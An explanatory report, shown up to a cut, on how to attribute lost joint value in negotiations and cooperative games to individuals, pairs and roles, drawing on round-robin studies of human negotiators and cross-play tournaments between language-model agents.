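The negotiator who takes value earns more than the one who finds trades, but does not change the joint score. If the joint score is fixed and every pair reaches a deal, one side's gain is the other's loss, so all individual and relationship effects on the joint score are zero, however much the negotiators differ in skill.

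### A round robin of four people

Suppose A, B, C and D all negotiate with one another. The best attainable joint score is always 20, and the six pairs average 14.

| Pair | Joint score | Expected from individual effects | Relationship effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| C and D | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| A and C | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B and D | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| A and D | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B and C | 17 | 16 | 1 |

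A's pairs average 12, which is 2 below the overall average. This difference understates A's effect, because A never negotiates with A and so has better partners than the others do. Multiplying the difference by (n − 1)/(n − 2), where n is the number of people in the group, corrects for this. The factor is 1.5 here, so A's individual effect is −3, and the other three people each have an effect of +1.

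A and B fell 10 points short of the Pareto frontier. The average pair loses 6 points, A's individual effect adds 3, B's removes 1, and their particular pairing adds 2. The model doesn't attribute the average loss of 6 points to anyone, because it only explains differences between people. If everyone in the group overlooked the same profitable trade, the loss wouldn't count toward anyone's individual effect, even if it made up most of the shortfall.

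We can divide the other 4 points with the Shapley value by using an average member of the group as the reference policy. On average, this person would score 15 with B, which is 5 more than A did, and 11 with A, which is 1 more than B did. Replacing both A and B would raise the score by 4. The interaction remainder is 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, which equals the relationship effect. The Shapley value splits this remainder equally, so A's share is 5 − 1 = 4 and B's is 1 − 1 = 0. A round robin is therefore a form of partner substitution that uses the other participants as replacements.

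The example also shows why the group needs at least four members. Three people form only three pairs, and the model can fit three scores perfectly by adjusting the mean and the individual effects, so relationship effects can't be estimated. Four people form six pairs, which is enough to detect relationship effects but not to tell which pairs they belong to. Two pairs with no member in common always get the same estimated relationship effect, so it is impossible to tell from the six scores whether A and B clashed or C and D did.

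Estimates of individual effects are also imprecise when people have few partners. If relationship effects and chance together have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of one person's effect is about 1.2 points in a group of four and 0.7 in a group of ten. Studying more groups improves the estimate of how much people differ in general, but it doesn't much improve the estimate for any one person. Even the general estimates need a lot of data. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) notes that its method for a more elaborate version of the model performs poorly with only a few small groups, such as 15 groups of five, although these would contain 150 pairs.

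### Why pairs should meet more than once

When each pair meets once and produces one score, the estimated relationship effect includes luck. The two negotiators may be badly matched, or one of them may have misread a number. Nestler and colleagues explain that the model can't separate a true relationship effect from measurement error here. In studies of judgments, psychologists can ask several related questions, such as whether someone seems nervous, calm or relaxed, and check whether the answers agree. A negotiation has only one joint score, so the pair has to negotiate again, ideally over a different but comparable problem. If both results fall below expectation by similar amounts, the cause is more likely to be the pair than luck.

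People remember their earlier meetings, so one negotiation can affect the next. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a two-round experiment in which negotiators who felt better about the first round achieved higher individual and joint results in the second, even after controlling for what they had earned in the first. Changing partners doesn't remove the problem completely. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which pride in one negotiation could harm a person's performance in the next with a different counterpart, although pride explained the effect only for men.

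People also learn the task. According to *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, negotiators who had learned to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another could apply this skill in new situations. They were much less able to transfer the skill of recognising shared interests. The AI agents in *Mind or Message?* also usually failed to recognise shared interests. Experience improved the human negotiators' results only on tasks where trading concessions could create value, so learning is a particular problem for studies of lost surplus.

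In the example above, suppose A met B while C met D in the first round. Both pairs scored 2 points less than expected, which is what would happen if all four people were still learning and nobody was badly matched. When four people play three rounds, each relationship effect estimated from the joint scores always equals the average for the round in which the pair met minus the overall average. Researchers with many groups can first subtract the typical score for each round, but this doesn't correct for some people learning faster than others.

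### How much follows the negotiator

Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, observes that people intuitively expect individual differences to matter in negotiation, but that the evidence for them has been relatively weak. Much of that evidence came from measuring a trait, such as extraversion, and testing whether it predicted results. A round-robin study can detect a consistently good negotiator even when the trait responsible is unknown.

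Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues used this approach in *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008). They put people in groups of four or five in which everyone negotiated with everyone else. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in objective performance (the points people earned) and 19% of the variation in subjective performance (how they felt about the negotiation).

The 46% is strong evidence that some people consistently earn more than others, but it doesn't tell us how much of a pair's lost surplus follows the individual. The exercise gave negotiators value to create as well as value to divide, and a person's points depend on both. To get from points to joint scores, we also need to know how actor and partner effects vary together. The variance of individual effects on the joint score is

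Var(a) = Var(α) + Var(β) + 2 Cov(α, β).

If the actor and partner effects each have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated, Var(a) is 8. If people who earn more do so entirely at their partners' expense, the covariance is −4 and Var(a) is zero. The percentages of variance in individual points could be the same in both cases.

There is some evidence that creating value and claiming it depend on different abilities. In one study of bargainers' traits, cognitive ability played no role when the two sides only divided a fixed amount, but it was strongly related to joint outcomes when they could create value. Kim and colleagues (2014, 2015) found no link between emotional intelligence and individual or joint economic gains, although partners of emotionally intelligent negotiators trusted them more and were more eager to work with them again. A good record in dividing a fixed amount is therefore weak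 evidence that a negotiator will avoid missing joint gains.

The percentages also depend on who takes part. Suppose that in a mixed group of people, individual effects on the joint score have a variance of 1 and relationship effects have a variance of 2. Each pair contains two individuals, so individual effects account for 2 of the 4 units of variance, or 50%. In a group of people with similar training, the variance of individual effects might be only 0.25. If the relationship variance stayed at 2, the individual share would fall to 20%, even though a person who belonged to both groups could behave the same way in each. The 46% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of any particular deal is due to the individuals.

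### Twins as stand-ins

Researchers can use twins to repeat a negotiation without the participants remembering the first one. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) had people negotiate with a series of partners while their twins negotiated separately with the partners' twins. The partners in each pair had no history with each other. If A does unusually well against B, and A's twin does unusually well against B's twin, luck is a less likely explanation.

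WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) describes a negotiation study of 124 pairs of twins recruited at an annual festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. The researchers took four pairs at a time and split each pair between two tents. In each tent, half of the people tried to sell fictional used furniture to the other half, for cash prizes of $1 to $20 depending on how well they did. About 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

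Elfenbein and colleagues found that twins got similar results to each other, but also tended to find the same opponents easy or difficult. Pair-specific effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For subjective results, individual differences explained more than twice as much as pair-specific effects.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 46% from the 2008 study, which left up to 54% for relationship effects and luck together. Relationship effects could have been the larger part there too. The twins study probably understates relationship effects, because a pair-specific effect appears in both tents only if both negotiators behave much as their twins do. Any difference between twins makes the two results less alike.

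The economic results, however, are mainly about how the two sides split the surplus. The negotiation was distributive, meaning that they were dividing a fixed amount. Any price they agreed on was on the Pareto frontier, so they could lose surplus only by failing to reach a deal, which happened in about one negotiation in 20. The study is therefore good evidence that some people are well suited to beating particular opponents, but it leaves open whether certain pairings are also prone to wasting value.

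### Consistent behaviour with different partners

A person may behave consistently and still get inconsistent results. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) studied behaviour directly in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*. They put negotiators in groups of four, where each person negotiated with the other three in turn, then coded a wide range of behaviours and applied the Social Relations Model to them.

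Actor effects were extensive, meaning that people tended to behave similarly whoever they faced. Partner effects were moderate, so some people drew similar behaviour out of everyone they met. People also reciprocated their partner's behaviour within pairs, beyond what either person's general habits would predict.

Together with the twins study, this suggests that results can be specific to a pair without people changing character from one partner to the next. The same opening demand may prompt one partner to make a counter-offer and another to walk away. The partner effects matter when judging a negotiator from a single conversation, because some of A's behaviour there is how people generally behave with B. Malloy uses the term "pseudounilaterality" for the mistake of treating behaviour in a pair as if it came from one side only.

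### When different dispositions do better together

Experiments that assign people's aims can show why pairs vary, whereas round robins show how much they vary. In a 2020 experiment at a European business school, 216 students formed 108 pairs and negotiated a patent licence, with 25 minutes to agree on a fee, a duration and a royalty. Each issue had nine options, which made 729 possible agreements, and each side knew only its own profits. The royalty mattered most to the buyer and least to the seller, so the pair could create value if the seller conceded on the royalty in return for a concession on another issue.

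The researchers told half of the students to care only about their own profit and the other half to maximise the two sides' joint profit. None of the students knew the other side's instructions. The table covers the 105 pairs that reached agreement.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Average joint profit | Problem-solving moves per 100 speaking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative negotiators | 28 | 4,482 | 7.3 |
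| Two individualistic negotiators | 28 | 4,484 | 7.8 |
| One of each | 49 | 4,726 | 9.5 |

If each disposition added a fixed amount to the joint score, mixed pairs would score halfway between the two uniform types, at about 4,483. They scored 243 points more. The uniform pairs had almost identical averages, so the individual effect of a cooperative rather than an individualistic aim was close to zero, and nearly all of the difference was specific to the combination.

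Adding up individual dispositions is therefore misleading. Replacing either negotiator in a cooperative pair with an individualist would raise the average by 243 points, but replacing both would raise it by only 2. The cooperative pairs lacked a difference in aims, which either negotiator could have supplied, so the 243-point gain doesn't show that cooperative negotiators were the problem. The interaction remainder is about −485, and each negotiator's Shapley share is about 1 point.

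The statistical evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.042 for the difference between the three types of pair. The averages also leave out one cooperative and two mixed pairs that failed to agree and so earned nothing, the largest loss a pair can suffer. Counting them as zeros reduces the mixed pairs' lead over the individualistic pairs from 242 points to 56, and their lead over the halfway point from 243 to about 134. The combination still seems to matter, but the size of its effect depends heavily on these three failures.

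In the recordings, mixed pairs did more problem solving, which statistically accounted for part of their higher profits, while individualistic pairs used more threats and other contentious tactics. Compromising was associated with lower profits in every type of pair. Two cooperative negotiators may therefore settle too quickly on a middle position, while in a mixed pair the individualist may keep pushing for a better deal and the cooperative partner may keep the search constructive. The benefit went mostly to the individualists, who earned more with cooperative partners than with each other. The cooperative negotiators' profits did not differ significantly with partner type.

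Other pairs can also do better than each person's habits would suggest. Wiltermuth and colleagues found in 2015 that a dominant negotiator and a submissive one could exchange information more effectively and reach better joint outcomes. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compares pairs in which both people cared about others, both cared mainly about themselves, or there was one of each. In all three types, the pairs with high joint gains shared more information about their priorities and were less contentious. The other strategies linked to high joint gains differed by type of pair, so the same tactic may need to be assessed differently depending on who uses it with whom.

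### Competitive players and the partners they create

Mixed pairs don't always benefit from their differences. In *Social Interaction Basis of Cooperators' and Competitors' Beliefs About Others* (1970), Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski studied people who played an experimental game without talking to each other. Cooperative players who faced competitive ones soon began to compete as well, apparently to protect themselves from exploitation. Competitive players were much less likely to start cooperating when their partners cooperated, and they tended to attribute their partners' competitive play to the partners' character rather than to their own behavior.

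In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mistake can survive a lot of experience. Suppose a group has two competitive players, who always defect, and two cooperative players, who start by cooperating but defect against a defector. Once play settles, the two cooperative players together score 6 per round, and every other pair scores 2. Each competitive player has seen all three partners end up defecting, so everyone else seems competitive. Each cooperative player has had one partner who cooperated and two who defected.

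In the later rounds of a mixed pair, both players behave identically, so an observer who saw only those rounds could not tell them apart. The round robin distinguishes them by their scores across partners. The competitive players' pairs all score 2, while the cooperative players' pairs average 3.33, which gives individual effects of −1 and +1 respectively. Asking the players would be less reliable. Malloy reports that people consistently assume that others feel and act towards them as they do towards those others, and that they overestimate how often this is true.

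In negotiation experiments, mixed groups have shifted toward both competition and cooperation. Weingart and colleagues (2007) studied groups of four and found that cooperative negotiators became more contentious in response to individualistic ones, who did not adjust in return. Schei and colleagues (2011) found that mixed pairs did about as well as cooperative ones, and that the cooperative member was more likely to start looking for mutual gains. The task probably explains some of the difference from Kelley and Stahelski's results. In a game without communication, the main way to resist a competitive partner is to compete, which lowers the pair's total payoff. In a negotiation over several issues, a person can refuse a bad offer and propose a trade that is better for both.

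### Joint output in teams

The clearest human evidence on joint scores comes from teams whose members all want the same thing. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) asked whether some people consistently make their teams do better than the members' separate skills would predict. They tested people alone on three tasks: finding the maximum of an unknown function, memorising words, images and stories, and solving visual patterns. They then randomly assigned people to teams of three, which did group versions of the same tasks. Each person worked in up to four teams over two lab visits, and the final sample contained 255 people who had worked in at least three teams.

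For each team, the researchers predicted a score from the members' individual results and compared it with the actual score. They called a person whose teams repeatedly beat their predictions a "team player". A chess grandmaster would improve a chess team but would not necessarily be a team player, because the prediction already includes the grandmaster's skill. The researchers had to assign people to teams randomly and repeatedly, because a good record on self-chosen teams might reflect good teammates, and a single team's result would not show which of its three members was responsible.

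Team players did exist. Having a member who scored one standard deviation higher on the team-player index raised team performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of the same difference in individual skill at the task. The index also predicted how well teams did on a code-breaking task that the researchers had not used to calculate it.

This is an individual effect on a score the whole team shares, so one member cannot gain at another's expense. It is small compared with everything else that affects a team's result. If the three members' effects add up, differences in the team-player index would account for about 5% of the variance in team performance, and differences in individual skill for about 12%. The rest includes luck, effects specific to a particular team, and anything else the two measures miss. A single bad result is therefore weak evidence about whether any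 one member was a poor team player.

Team players scored higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes. They did not differ from other participants in gender, age, education or personality, and IQ did not predict who was a team player once Weidmann and Deming controlled for skill at the task. Teams with good team players were more likely to keep working until their time ran out, and the effect appeared even when members did parts of the task separately. The researchers suggest that team players may get their teammates to try harder. If so, some of the improvement credited to team players comes from their teammates' work, and a record of who solved which problem would not show the team player's influence.

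## Cross-play tournaments between AI agents

In a cross-play tournament, every AI agent plays every other agent on the same task, and the joint scores go into a table. Unlike people, the agents can start each game with no memory of the last one, and each can play an exact copy of itself.

### Reading the table

A tournament of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 mixed pairs. If the task has two roles, such as buyer and seller, each pair also plays with the roles swapped, which doubles the number of mixed cells in the results table. The n pairings of an agent with its own copy form the table's diagonal. With two roles, four agents fill 16 cells and 32 agents fill 1,024, so large studies usually run only some of the mixed pairs. Researchers also repeat each pairing because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

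| Part of the table | What it measures | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's average across partners | Its individual effect on the joint score | No agent meets itself in cross-play, so a strong agent has slightly weaker partners than its rivals do |
| Difference between the two role orders | Which role suits each agent | Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt |
| Residual | The pair-specific effect | It includes luck unless the pair plays many times |
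| Self-play gap | How far an agent's score with its copy departs from what its other results predict | Copies share the same habits, good and bad |

The additive equation from the round-robin studies gives all of these except the role difference, and its residuals are the relationship effects. The self-play gap is the agent's score with its copy minus the sum of the overall average and twice the agent's individual effect. Comparing self-play with the agent's plain cross-play average would be misleading, because a weak agent would score lower with its copy than with stronger partners even if self-play had no effect of its own.

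### A tournament of four models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran each of the 12 ordered pairings of their four models ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 50 rounds per run. They report the distance between the players' behaviour and a Nash equilibrium rather than the payoffs. In this game the distance is √(2p² + 2q²), where p and q are the two players' rates of cooperation, so it is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

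Every pair of larger models had a distance of exactly 2 in every run. Pairs that included Llama-3-8B had average distances between 0.07 and 0.09. At those distances, the two players together cooperated at most four or five times in 50 rounds, so their joint payoff was between about 2.1 and 2.3 per round. The table rounds the joint payoffs to 2 and 6.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
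|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The overall average, excluding the diagonal, is 4. Each larger model averages 4.67 with the other three, and Llama-3-8B averages 2. These averages differ from 4 by 0.67 and −2. Multiplying both differences by 1.5, the correction for a group of four, gives individual effects of +1 for each larger model and −3 for Llama-3-8B. The equation fits every mixed pair exactly, since 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.

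When a pair in mutual defection is analysed on its own, each agent has a Shapley share of 2. The tournament results support a different division for the pair of Llama models, with Qwen2.5-72B as the reference policy. Replacing the small Llama model with Qwen raises the score from 2 to 6, replacing the large one leaves it at 2, and replacing both gives 6. The Shapley shares are therefore 4 for the small model and 0 for the large one. The equal shares measure what either player could have done by cooperating in a given round, while the unequal shares measure what another model would have achieved over the whole game, including its effect on how the partner played.

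The otherwise perfect fit fails for Llama-3-8B on the diagonal, where each model is paired with its copy. The equation correctly predicts 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 for a larger model, but for Llama-3-8B it predicts 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, which is impossible because no outcome of the game has a total below 2. The actual score was about 2, so the self-play gap is 4.

One habitual defector is enough to bring a pair down to mutual defection, because the larger models soon defect in return. A second defector can do no further damage, so this gap does not mean that the small model cooperates well with itself. The mixed pairs could not reveal this interaction because only one model in the tournament habitually defected, so no mixed pair had two habitual defectors.

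Adding a fifth model that played just like Llama-3-8B would lower the overall average to 3.2 and change the individual effects to about +1.07 for each larger model and −1.6 for each of the two defectors. The equation would no longer fit exactly, and Llama-3-8B's effect would be little more than half its former size, although its play would be the same.

If all the partners were defectors, the four models would all score 2, as they do with Llama-3-8B in the first column of the table. Suppose instead that a share s of the partners cooperate with cooperators and the rest always defect. A larger model's pairs then average 2 + 4s, and the small model's pairs average 2. The difference, 4s, ranges from 0 to 4 depending only on the partners.

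The result also depends on how the researchers presented the game. When they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", Llama-3-8B chose the cooperative option 72% of the time with its copy, while the three larger models did so between 36% and 52% of the time. These rates varied a lot between runs, but they don't support the small model's effect of −3. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, copies of Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, though they had cooperated in every round when they answered with one word.

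All four models are also much older and weaker than current ones, so the example is more useful for showing how to analyse a tournament than for predicting how today's systems behave.

### When a copy is a bad partner

Self-play can also make an agent look worse than it is. With randomness turned off, the two Qwen2.5-32B copies chose different events in all 50 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. With the usual randomness, the model coordinated almost perfectly as player A with Llama-3-70B or Qwen2.5-72B, which both nearly always chose the opera when playing their own copies. Two players who both keep switching can continue to miscoordinate, but a partner who sticks to one choice probably breaks the pattern.

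This game also shows why a tournament should record payoffs. The two Qwen copies each chose the opera half of the time, 0.33 from the nearest equilibrium, and scored zero. Two players who alternated in step would choose the opera just as often and be at the same distance, but they would score a total of 3 per round, the highest possible.

Running both role orders also guards against mistaking the effect of a role for a trait of the model. In 11 of the 12 mixed pairings, the players settled mostly or entirely on the opera, player A's favourite, so a model that was always player A would have looked like a tough bargainer. The prompt also listed the opera first, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could not tell whether the models were deferring to player A or picking the first option.

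### Who speaks first

Several newer tournaments use tasks in which both agents have the same goal. Neither can gain by lowering the joint score, so a shortfall comes from poor skill or poor coordination.

In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues had pairs of language models guide a single marker through a maze. Each model's map hid about half of the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on each move and could communicate in any way. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and received partial credit for getting closer to it.

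The researchers first gave each of 32 models both partial maps and had it solve the maze alone. Adding a solo test like this to a tournament is useful because it separates skill at the task from skill at working with others. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than they did alone. One pair of Grok-3 copies went wrong because one copy gave coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row.

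The researchers ran each mixed pair of selected models at least 50 times. The order of speaking made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 (±0.04) when o3 began and 0.62 (±0.06) when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 began, it proposed a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the information it lacked. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less careful style.

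This pair would therefore score higher in a tournament where o3 always began than in one where it always replied. The difference is hard to assign to one model, since GPT-4.1-mini opened badly and o3 failed to correct the opening. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports similar influence in open-ended debates, where Claude Haiku tended to pull its partners towards its own style and GPT-4.1 nano was easily pulled towards its partners' styles.

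Davidson and colleagues also replaced agents partway through a conversation. When o3 wrote only the opening message before a copy of the weaker model replaced it, the pair's results improved substantially. o3 had seen only half of the map when it wrote that message, so it could not have supplied the solution. When two weak models began and o3 took over from one of them, it helped less the longer they had been talking. The measured effect of replacing an agent can therefore depend on when it is replaced as well as on which agent replaces it.

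A stronger partner usually helped a weaker model, but most mixed pairs scored lower than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Some scored lower than either model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini were one such pair, so their loss cannot come only from the weaker model holding back the stronger one.

### Different skills in different roles

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player, the Defuser, can see and handle a bomb but has no instructions. The other, the Expert, has the manual but cannot see the bomb. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested five models in all 25 pairings of Defuser and Expert. They used simple bombs with one puzzle each and stopped the clock while the models were writing. Each pairing attempted 110 bombs, and the table gives the percentage defused.

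| Defuser | Expert: Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Success ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%. The choice of Defuser mattered more than the choice of Expert, with averages ranging from 8.9% to 31.5% across Defusers and from 15.5% to 28.0% across Experts. A strong Expert could not make up for a weak Defuser. As Defuser, InternVL never defused more than 12.7% of the bombs, whichever Expert it was paired with.

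Because the roles are so different, each model needs a separate individual effect for each role. Fitting these effects to the 20 mixed pairs gives an overall average of 20.0% and the following results, with the effects and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Effect as Defuser | Effect as Expert | Predicted self-play | Actual self-play | Self-play gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +11.6 | +8.1 | 39.7 | 39.1 | −0.6 |
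| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.3 | +3.5 | 24.8 | 20.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | +8.5 | −1.5 | 26.9 | 38.2 | +11.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | −13.2 | −4.7 | 2.1 | 12.7 | +10.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | −8.2 | −5.5 | 6.3 | 10.9 | +4.6 |

GPT-5.2 was a good Defuser and a slightly below-average Expert, so a single score for its overall skill would leave out most of what the tournament found. It also did better when paired with a copy of itself than its other results predict. InternVL's gap is harder to interpret, because success rates cannot fall below zero and an additive equation tends to predict rates that are too low for the weakest pairs.

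The fit also corrects for the lack of pairings between a model and a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 had the lowest plain average of any Expert, at 16.4%, but that average excludes GPT-5.2 as a Defuser, and it was one of the two best Defusers. It ranks third as an Expert by fitted effect.

Parekh and colleagues treat compatibility between particular models as a hypothesis. They point out that Gemini did better as Defuser with InternVL's advice than with GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.2 was the better Expert on average. Gemini defused 21 of 110 bombs with InternVL and 15 of 110 with GPT-5.2, a difference that could easily be luck. The self-play gaps have standard errors of roughly 5 points, so only the two largest stand out, and neither is conclusive.

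### Does a mixed team fall in between?

If two agents' effects add up, a mixed pair should score halfway between the two self-play scores. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested something close to this in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) using Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of clues. A perfect score is 25. In the version where models had to track the game state themselves, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3.

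The researchers then put one Grok-3-mini in teams of two to five players, with o4-mini filling the other places. The mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play averages. Where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points. This suggests that each model kept some of its skill in the mixed team. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, one Llama-3-8B removed all of the benefit of a cooperative partner. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because they tested only one combination of models.

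Earlier Hanabi programs often learned private conventions in self-play and scored much worse with programs they hadn't trained with. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found that recent language models can largely avoid this problem when they write a program to play the game. Each model had up to two hours to write, test and revise its program. It could test the program only with a copy of that program, but was told to make it play well with programs written independently.

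For each model, the researchers collected six programs and tested all 30 ordered pairings of different programs, with 1,024 games per pairing. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents from ordinary self-play training scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with agents from other training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 both with their own copies and with each other, and programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own copies and 137 with each other.

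Different models were also compatible with each other, and the most capable ones tended to do best together. The pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall. Cross-play still lowered some scores. In another layout, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies of themselves but 120 with one another.

Greater capability alone did not make the models compatible. When the researchers told them to maximise their self-play scores, the stronger models scored higher but also had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. An agent's individual effect in a tournament can therefore reflect its instructions as well as its capability.

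### Tournaments where interests conflict

In a negotiation or a social dilemma, an agent may earn more by lowering the joint score, so its results in bomb disposal or Hanabi are weak evidence of how much surplus it would waste in those settings. An agent may also score poorly with one group of partners because they disagree about norms rather than because it lacks skill.

The largest mixed-motive tournament in this section is the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents from 25 teams. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. All the agents ran on the same language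 model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

Teams could practise with one set of scenarios and partners, but the organisers ranked the agents on a set the teams had not seen. The new partners included stubborn characters, naive altruists and players who cooperated only if others did. Most groups offered a real opportunity to cooperate, and a few contained uncooperative partners to test whether an agent could protect itself.

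Each agent played in two kinds of group. As a "visitor", it was in the minority among the organisers' characters, which tests how it adapts to others. As a "resident", several copies of it made up the majority, which tests whether its cooperation continues when a few outsiders are present. The visitor results are closer to an individual effect. The resident results also reflect how well the copies work together, as do the scores on the diagonal of a cross-play table.

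The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, possibly because they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

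Because raw scores were not comparable between scenarios, the organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating, which depends on who beats whom. The drawback for attribution is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. If agent X scores 0.50 to agent Y's 0.49 in nine scenarios, and 0.10 to Y's 0.90 in a tenth, X wins nine of the ten comparisons, but Y has the higher average, 0.53 to 0.46.

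Smith and colleagues checked the ranking with three other voting-style methods, and the same three agents ranked highest each time. This suggests that the top three do not depend on the choice of method. It does not show that the same agents would win with other partners, since all of the rankings used the same games.

### Choosing and weighting the partners

The partners in a tournament should resemble the ones the agent will meet in use, in similar proportions, but this is hard to achieve. Chirra and colleagues point out that a varied set of unfamiliar partners may still be unlike any real ones, so they tested their Hanabi programs with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

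| Hanabi agent | With its copy | With others of its kind | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play training with more randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

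The second row shows the danger of testing agents only with similar partners. Encouraging more random play during training almost eliminated the loss between separately trained agents, so they would have looked like excellent partners in a tournament among themselves. However, they scored less than half as much with the two kinds of outside bot.

An agent's average score also depends on how its partners are weighted. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 about the human conventions raised its score with the convention bot by 5.4 points but lowered its score with the other bots by 1.2. The advice therefore raises its average score only if the convention bot makes up more than about 18% of the partners. Entering several versions of one model in a tournament also changes the weights, because that model's habits count several times. Grouping similar agents and giving each group a fixed weight would limit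 this effect.

Weak partners can hide differences between agents or even reverse their ranking. When Sonnet was the Defuser in *GPTNT*, the five Experts' results ranged from 20.9% to 40.9%, and InternVL was the worst Expert. When InternVL was the Defuser, the range was only 6.4% to 12.7%, and InternVL was the best Expert. Most of the second ranking could be luck, because the Expert's quality hardly affects the result when almost every attempt fails.

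Exploitable partners cause a different distortion, which is easy to calculate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The next table gives the long-run joint payoff per round for three kinds of agent, with the agent's own payoff in brackets. The conditional cooperator plays tit-for-tat.

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6 (3) | 6 (3) | 5 (0) |
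| Cooperates conditionally | 6 (3) | 6 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Always defects | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |

The defector lowers the joint payoff by only 1 point when its partners always cooperate, and it earns more than anyone else. When its partners are conditional cooperators, it lowers the joint payoff by 4 points and earns less than the cooperative agents. In a mixture of all three kinds of partner, a defector earns more than a conditional cooperator whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. A tournament that ranks agents by their own payoffs can therefore give first place to the agent that lowers joint payoffs the most, because too many of the other agents cooperate unconditionally.

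Ranking by joint payoff avoids that error but can put an exploited agent first. If every partner defects, the unconditional cooperator has the highest joint payoff, 5, but all 5 points go to its partner. Reporting both agents' payoffs for each type of partner, rather than a single average, would show this.

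## Evidence from transcripts and records of conduct

A tournament can show that pairs including a particular agent tend to lose value, but not what the agent does to cause the loss. A record of the interaction may contain the act responsible, such as refusing a trade that would have helped both sides, breaking a promise, withholding information or ignoring a request. It can also provide evidence when two agents have met only once and nobody can rerun their interaction. It is hard to work out how many points an act lost, because an obvious fault may make no difference to the pair's score, while a reasonable-looking choice may lower it a great deal.

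### Promises in a trading game

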